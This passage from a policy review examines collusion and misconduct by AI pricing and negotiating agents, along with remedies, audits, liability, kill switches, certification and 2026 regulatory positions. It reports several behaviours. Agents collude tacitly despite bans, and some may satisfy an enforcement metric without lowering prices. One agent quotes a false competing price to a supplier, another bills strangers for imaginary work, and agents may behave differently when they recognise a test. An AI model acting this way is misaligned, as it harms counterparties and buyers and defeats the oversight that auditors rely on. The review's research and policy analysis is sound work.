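*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments on remedies, compared a written ban with rules that a program enforced. It used the market from Lin and colleagues, in which two firms can divide two products between them. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against copies of themselves and against each other, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

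In the enforced version, a program checked the firms' quantities against fixed thresholds, without using a language model. A firm that seemed to be dividing the market got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension of, for example, five rounds. The rules were public, every agent saw its current status, and a firm could earn relief by competing again. The researchers expect such rules to deter collusion when

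chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ extra profit from colluding

In the two-seller pricing market, each seller earns an extra 0.115 per round when both charge the monopoly price. If the chance of a sanction were 20%, the sanction would have to cost a seller at least 0.57, or about two and a half rounds of competitive profit, to offset that gain.

The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms specialised and how concentrated sales were, compared with the competitive outcome. The average score was 3.10 with no rules, 3.02 with the written ban and 1.82 with enforcement. The most severe score occurred in 50% of runs with no rules, 44% with the written ban and 6% with enforcement. Enforcement lowered the score for all three models and all three mixed pairs, while the written ban raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 2.93 to 3.60.

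This is good evidence that enforcement did more than a ban alone, but not that the agents stopped trying to collude. The program issued 427 fines, almost five per run, so many firms offended again after their first fine. It also fined firms for specialisation and concentration, which the score also measures, so the agents may have learned to satisfy the measure without lowering prices much. Total profits fell by 16%, partly because of the fines.

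Fines can also fail to reduce collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a language model acting as a warden set the fines, usually at a few percent of profit. The profit gain hardly changed, at 0.39 with fines compared with 0.44 without them. The fines in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment were far larger and followed rules that the firms could predict. This may explain why the results differ, although the markets also differ.

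### Ending a habit that has already formed

Most of these remedies were in place from the first round, whereas a real authority would often intervene only after agents had been colluding for months. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied that situation with a task that did not involve prices. Two agents each examined a piece of code and then judged the other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept the work only after reading the complete log of how the other had done it, but messages were limited to 200 characters, which was too short for any log. Agents therefore had to reject the work to obey the rule, but the rewards usually favoured accepting it.

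Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept. For each of three models, he saved the histories of 15 pairs just after their second collusive episode, then restarted every pair from that point with one change. The table gives the share of later episodes that were collusive.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
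| Rewards end, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards end and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained penalty had much less effect here than in Garra's market. It lasted at most four episodes, versus 300 rounds there, and it only cancelled the reward for correctly accepting good work, so an agent gained nothing by rejecting that work.

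Replacing one agent did not stop the other's collusive behavior. After the rewards ended, the remaining agent still accepted 73%, 99% and 56% of its new partner's work, depending on the model, although the new partner never accepted anything. If the rewards continued, new partners learned to accept too. Collusion appeared within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs with one experienced agent, compared with 4 of 15 with two new ones. Deleting only part of the agents' memory usually did not stop the collusion either.

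Collusion nearly stopped as soon as Cahyono lifted the message limit that had caused it by blocking complete logs. Agents that had been colluding then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. They had broken a rule that, under the limit, nobody could follow while still doing useful checks.

Wiping a pricing agent's memory might not help buyers, because a new agent may not start at the competitive price. In a small pricing trial with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono found that new agents opened above the monopoly price, so replacing a colluding agent ended the old arrangement but raised prices. The cause is also harder to identify in a market, where the profit from high prices is real and no one can simply remove it. Changing the market data an agent sees may come closest to fixing the problem, since Bichler and colleagues got near-competitive prices from the same model that way.

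### What investigators can learn from the text

Written reasoning is still useful once an authority has a reason to investigate. If two sellers hold a price of 1.925, notes about avoiding a price war suggest that the agents expect retaliation, while notes describing customers as barely sensitive to price suggest a mistake. Neither kind of note is conclusive, but the investigator can test either explanation by rerunning the agent with a different rival or different sales figures. Lee and Park recommend similar tests with hypothetical price changes, and warn that an agent may behave differently if it recognises the test.

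Asking an agent directly may also help. In another small trial, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log. The partner lost 10 points if an agent truthfully answered "no", yet none of the 60 answers from colluding agents was false. The trial tested only one model and one simple factual question, and an agent may answer less accurately when asked why it chose a price.

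An agent's written reasoning is much more useful with a record of what the agent knew. Bichler and colleagues argue that auditors need to examine an agent's model and instructions and also how the firm deploys it. A log should therefore include the model version, the instructions, the market data and notes the agent had at each decision, and any change a person made to its price. An investigator could then recreate the decision instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

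One firm's log cannot show what its competitors' agents were doing, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) concludes that no single firm's records can establish collusion. Even a note that reads "keep the price high, since the other seller will follow" shows only what one agent expected, not that the two sellers had an understanding.

An agent's written reasoning is even weaker evidence when it looks harmless. GPT-5 described its market accurately in its reasoning while its prices stayed above the competitive level, and a firm that expected authorities to rely on such text could choose an agent that writes very little. Keppo and colleagues note that authorities act against conduct because they cannot verify how human executives reason either. For pricing agents, this means checking prices, sales and costs even when the written reasoning looks innocent.

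## Which of these tools would work for AI agents with wider economic authority?

Owner liability, spending limits and detailed records would work, with some changes, for AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate. Limits on shared data would work less well, because a general agent can reveal a secret in any message it writes. Audits that compare prices with a competitive benchmark would often fail, because many things these agents trade have no competitive price. Tests before deployment are cheap, but they are weak evidence of how an agent will behave with other instructions or other rivals.

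### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which agents did all the trading in a small second-hand market. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, in interviews of under ten minutes. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend, posted listings on Slack and haggled in ordinary English. The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without anyone approving them first, and the employees then handed over the goods.

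Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run counted. In two of the runs, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus made about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

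The people with the weaker model did not notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Instructions had a much larger effect on GPT-4's prices in the two-seller market, so Anthropic's result may not hold elsewhere. Anthropic's participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, so they had little reason to cheat one another.

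### What changes with wider authority

A pricing agent only changes prices. In *The Future of Agentic AI*, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, describes agents that assess goals, plan their work and carry it out with people and other agents. Such an agent can choose a supplier, promise a delivery date or offer a favour in return for a discount. Its instructions may change with every task.

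It is also harder to say what price an agent with wider authority should have reached. In the two-seller market, a formula gives the competitive price of 1.473. A used bike has one seller and perhaps two interested buyers, so ordinary bargaining could end anywhere between the least the seller would accept and the most a buyer would pay. In Project Deal, the same buyer and seller settled on $38 one time and $65 another.

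Human approval, on the other hand, gets easier. A shop that reprices every 15 minutes sets 672 prices a week for each product, whereas each Project Deal participant made about five deals in the week, which a person can easily check. Approval would have stopped one man's agent from buying him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It would not have stopped Haiku from selling too cheaply, because its users saw nothing wrong with those deals even afterwards.

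### Who pays for the harm?

Liability works if someone is legally responsible for the agent, the victims notice the harm and the responsible party can pay. The first condition generally holds, since courts already treat what a firm's software does as the firm's own act. On consumer law, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's competition authority, similarly tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company built it.

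Liability also covers conduct unrelated to cartels. In a vending simulation, Opus 5.5 got a lower price on soda by quoting a false competing price. A real supplier could probably have sued for misrepresentation without proving an agreement among competitors.

But that supplier would first have to find out that the figure was false. Even the triple damages in American cartel cases cover the expected harm only if victims win at least one case in three. The responsible party may also be unable to pay. The agent that billed strangers more than $12,000 for imaginary work had a budget of $300. Owners with few assets might therefore need insurance or a deposit before their agents can send invoices or sign contracts.

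Responsibility can also be unclear when several companies are involved. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises what the DRCF calls the "many hands problem", in which one company supplies the model, another builds a product around it and a third deploys it. The DRCF sees a role for the model supplier in monitoring and emergency controls, for the product builder in adapting those controls to the product, and for the deployer in overseeing the agent while it runs. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, the regulators add that interactions between many agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility".

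A simple answer is to let the victim claim compensation from the firm that deployed the agent and leave that firm to recover the money from its suppliers. The deploying firm chose the agent and can negotiate a contract with its vendor, which a stranger who receives a false invoice cannot do.

### Secrets in ordinary sentences

The RealPage settlement limits what a vendor may take from its customers' confidential records. That approach depends on the sensitive information sitting in a database and reaching competitors through a calculation that someone can inspect. A negotiating agent has sensitive information in its instructions. In Project Deal, the instructions were based on what each person wanted to buy and sell, and for how much. An agent that writes "my client can go to $80, but let's start at $55" reveals more than most pooled databases would.

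Rules for general agents would therefore have to separate clients rather than types of data. A vendor that negotiates for two competing firms could keep a separate memory for each and never use what one client's agent learned to help the other client. Firms could also block messages to competitors when an agent has no reason to write to them. That won't always be possible, because competitors sometimes trade with each other, as the vending agents did when they bought stock from rivals. In those cases the firm would have to keep and check the messages.

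### Monitors and audits

RealPage's court-appointed monitor can read the company's code, but code reveals little about an agent whose decisions come from a language model. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, existing supervision of trading software assumes that someone has written down the logic behind each decision, that the firm's books show the system's current state, and that an approved version always does the same thing with the same inputs. LLM agents break all three assumptions. They store beliefs in their own memory, can respond differently to the same input, and may change when the vendor updates the model.

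A monitor would therefore need to run the agent as well as read about it. It would be more practical to put monitors in the companies that develop the models than in every firm that uses one. The French competition authority's *AI agents* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the market. But the firms that use the models write most of the instructions, so a monitor would also have to examine a sample of real deployments.

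The regret audit has a different problem, because it needs a sales estimate for every option the agent had. An agent that chooses among ten suppliers as well as 15 prices has 150 options. If it tries each one a tenth as often, the record that guarantees a reliable verdict becomes about 10,000 times longer, and it was already billions of rounds long for a single product.

Project Deal suggests a more practical benchmark. Anthropic could tell that Haiku's sellers had done badly because Opus had sold the same goods in a parallel market. An auditor could give a sample of a firm's past tasks to a second agent and compare the results, although the auditor would have to simulate the people on the other side. The auditor could detect a poor negotiator this way, but not collusion if the second agent had the same habits as the first.

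### Records that let someone replay a decision

Every other check depends on good records, but none of the studies surveyed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* recorded everything a reviewer would need to reconstruct a single decision.

An agent's memory is the hardest part to oversee. In the survey's invented example, a trading agent reads an altered headline on day 1 and stores the false belief that a company's prospects are good. It buys shares on days 3 and 5, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review. A log of the two orders would look normal, so the reviewer needs to know when the false belief entered the agent's memory and which later decisions relied on it.

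The agent's records also show 3,000 shares, while the broker's statement shows 2,800. Records that the agent cannot change are better evidence than its own. For a negotiating agent, such records include the counterparties' copies of the emails.

Even with better logs, investigators may not be able to tell quickly what caused a failure. The survey reports that on one benchmark of failures by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Keeping the records would still let investigators return to a case as these methods improve.

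### Two canneries and one grower

Suppose two canneries use purchasing agents built on the same model. A grower has 1,000 crates of tomatoes and will accept $6.50 a crate or more. A crate is worth $10 to either cannery, and each could use all 1,000. Both agents offer $6.50, and the grower sells 500 crates to each.

Each cannery earns $3.50 a crate on 500 crates, or $1,750. If either offered $6.51, it would get all 1,000 crates and earn $3,490. Competing buyers would keep outbidding each other until the price was close to $10, and the grower would receive nearly $10,000 instead of $6,500.

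If the grower instead has 2,000 crates, each cannery can buy all it needs at $6.50, and a higher offer would only cost it money. The same two offers are then ordinary hard bargaining. An auditor who sees only the offers cannot tell these cases apart, and neither cannery's price records show the size of the harvest.

If the harvest is small, the next step is to find out why the offers matched. Cartel law protects sellers as well as buyers. In 1948 the US Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act to sugar refiners that had agreed on what to pay beet growers, and Article 101 of the EU treaty expressly mentions purchase prices. But a violation requires an agreement or, in Europe, at least a concerted practice.

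| How the offers came to match | Unlawful under cartel law? | Best evidence | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents agreed by email | Yes | Both firms' messages | Blocking messages between competing buyers |
| A shared vendor passed on one cannery's planned offer | Probably, if both canneries knew of the arrangement | The vendor's records | A separate memory for each client |
| Each agent saw the other's offer and chose not to beat it | Usually not | Replays with a different rival offer | Hiding rivals' offers |
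| Two copies of one model made the same choice | No | Replays with no rival offer | Different models or instructions |

Identical offers, which would normally make an investigator suspicious, are weaker evidence of collusion when the agents share a model. In the Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their work, so two agents picked at random would have matched at least 35% of the time. Shared models will also be common. If firms chose developers in line with the French market shares, two firms picked at random would have the same developer at least 23% of the time.

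With complete records, an investigator could rerun one cannery's agent and change a single fact. If the agent offers $7.01 when its rival offers $7, it will compete for the tomatoes. If it stays at $6.50 even when it is about to lose the whole harvest, it has probably misunderstood the market. If it holds back only when the rival can see its offer and respond, it is behaving like a tacit colluder. In the last two cases the grower loses money and may have no legal claim.

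No rule about confidential data would help the grower if two copies of the model reasoned the same way. The canneries could instruct their agents to consider how scarce the crop is, but they have no reason to, because they profit from the mistake.

### Controls from the stock market

Financial regulators have dealt with fast, autonomous software for longer than competition authorities have. The Market Access Rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

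The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, place similar duties on investment firms. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it or changing it substantially, and then introduce it within preset limits. Staff must monitor trading in real time and be able to cancel every open order at once with a "kill" function.

The Market Access Rule was already in force when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On that server, a reused setting switched on an old function that no longer tracked how much of an order it had filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

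The trades averaged about 100 shares, so a size limit on single orders would have caught almost none of them. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it did not block any orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, and nobody acted on them. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked.

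A purchasing agent's limit should therefore cover its total spending, take effect automatically and be enforced by a party the agent doesn't control, such as the company that processes its payments. Invoices and messages need separate caps, since a spending limit does not stop an agent from billing strangers. A ban on selling below cost would have blocked the one-dollar Cybertruck.

A kill switch is less useful for agents that make contracts. It can withdraw offers that nobody has accepted, but the firm may already be bound by accepted ones. Slow starts, with low limits that rise as the agent proves reliable, would reduce this risk.

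None of these controls would catch collusion. Two sellers could raise their prices from 1.473 to 1.925 in three steps of 10% or less, and an offer of $6.50 for tomatoes would pass any reasonable limit on price or spending. The controls are best at preventing sudden, expensive mistakes.

Financial regulators have not fully adapted their rules to LLM agents either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI out of the new version. The EU's securities regulator, by contrast, holds a firm fully responsible for trading algorithms it gets from others.

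### Should agents need a certificate?

Passing tests before deployment could become a condition of using an agent. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, whose experiments with warnings and fines had mixed results, argues for certifying agents before they make market decisions. Certification would protect people before any harm occurs, which liability cannot do, and firms would know in advance which agents they may use.

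*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) proposes a milder version, in which firms would test pricing agents with several wordings of their instructions and disclose the instructions they use. In the paper's experiment, two Gemini agents, each acting for a firm, decided how much of two products to make. Each firm took over one product within two rounds when the instructions stressed efficiency, but the firms took five rounds to specialise even partially when the instructions stressed beating the competitor.

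This is weak evidence of collusion, because each version ran for only ten rounds and firms may specialise for innocent reasons. The larger GPT-4 experiments support the broader point that harmless-looking instructions can change the outcome. Firms should disclose their instructions only to an authority, though, because a competitor that could read them could coordinate more easily.

Cost is not a serious obstacle to testing. If an agent behaves well in 299 independent test runs, an examiner can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of such runs. A simple pricing run cost Brazil's competition authority 18 cents, so 299 runs would cost about $54. Testing 50 combinations of instructions and rivals this way would cost under $3,000, although testing current models that run whole businesses would cost much more.

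It is difficult to certify an agent from test runs because its prices depend on how its owner connects it to the market and which rivals it meets. A certificate for the model alone would therefore mean little. The agent may also recognise the test and behave differently, and a test for price fixing would miss other misconduct, such as lying to suppliers.

Certification might also reduce competition among developers. Small developers may not be able to afford repeated tests, while a large company can spread the cost over millions of users. With fewer developers, competing firms would use the same model in more markets.

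A certificate for a specific deployment would be easier to defend. It could cover one model version with a fixed set of tools, a spending limit and no private channel to competitors, and lapse when any of these changed. Authorities could reserve it for agents that can commit large sums or deal with many people. It should not replace checks on the running system. Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate that the Market Access Rule requires, but the SEC found it defective because it did not confirm that the firm's controls complied with the rule.

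### What regulators said in 2026

Regulators in Britain, France and Singapore say that existing law applies to AI agents. This at least partly contradicts Anthropic, which wrote in April that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". The regulators worry about different things, however.

The British regulators have concentrated on personal agents, which act for consumers. The DRCF's four members are the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the privacy regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom. Their joint statement of October 30, introduced in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing rules apply to these agents and how the four will work together. On November 16 they wrote to ministers to set out what they expect of firms launching such products (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026),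 in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

The CMA has given the most practical detail. In its March guidance, it tells businesses to test agents before deployment, have a person check their decisions and fix problems quickly. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but breaking consumer law can cost a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

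When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on November 24, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers must let people easily control what an agent can access and how much it does on its own. Meta had changed its terms after several weeks of talks with the CMA. Six days after the launch, the FCA also called for clear limits on agents and gave firms examples of good and poor practice, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

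France's authority is more concerned with who will control access to customers. In Opinion 26-A-05, published on July 17, it warns that agents could favour their developers' own services or partners when recommending products. AI agents now send online shops less than 5% of their traffic, but that share could reach 20–25% by 2030. The authority wants users to be able to move their data to another agent, and wants open technical standards that no dominant company controls.

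The French authority would use existing law and guidelines before any new legislation, and prefers that new rules come from the EU. In the full opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026) also asks public experts to carry out technical studies of agents, including experiments. It mentions collusion only briefly, reporting that companies it consulted saw a risk if agents began to take part in price negotiations, as the canneries' agents do.

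Singapore's Competition and Consumer Commission (CCS) gives collusion more prominence but relies on firms to check themselves. Its November 27 market study warned that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices, according to Xinhua's *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers* (2026). The CCS expects the country's market for AI agents to develop competitively unless dominant providers shut out rival agents. The CCS (2026) and another government agency have developed a toolkit that lets AI developers and users assess their own compliance. Galvez (2026) describes the country's approach as light-touch and based on voluntary standards.

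Liability can be strong even where checks are voluntary. Jones Day's *AI and Antitrust in Singapore* (2026) advises companies that they remain responsible for tools they buy from others, and that Singapore's competition authority expects them to assess in advance whether an AI system could coordinate prices. Alvin Koh, the authority's chief executive, told MLex that investigators would not find "a smoking gun between human actors". That is true of agents that only watch prices, but LLM agents that negotiate by email often leave incriminating messages.

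Neither the CMA's guidance nor the French recommendations would require a firm to get a certificate before using an agent, and Singapore's toolkit is a self-assessment. The CMA's guidance would also do little for the tomato grower, because consumer law protects people who buy for themselves, not businesses that sell to other businesses. In Singapore, the canneries would at least have to explain why they had not checked whether their agents might make the same offer.
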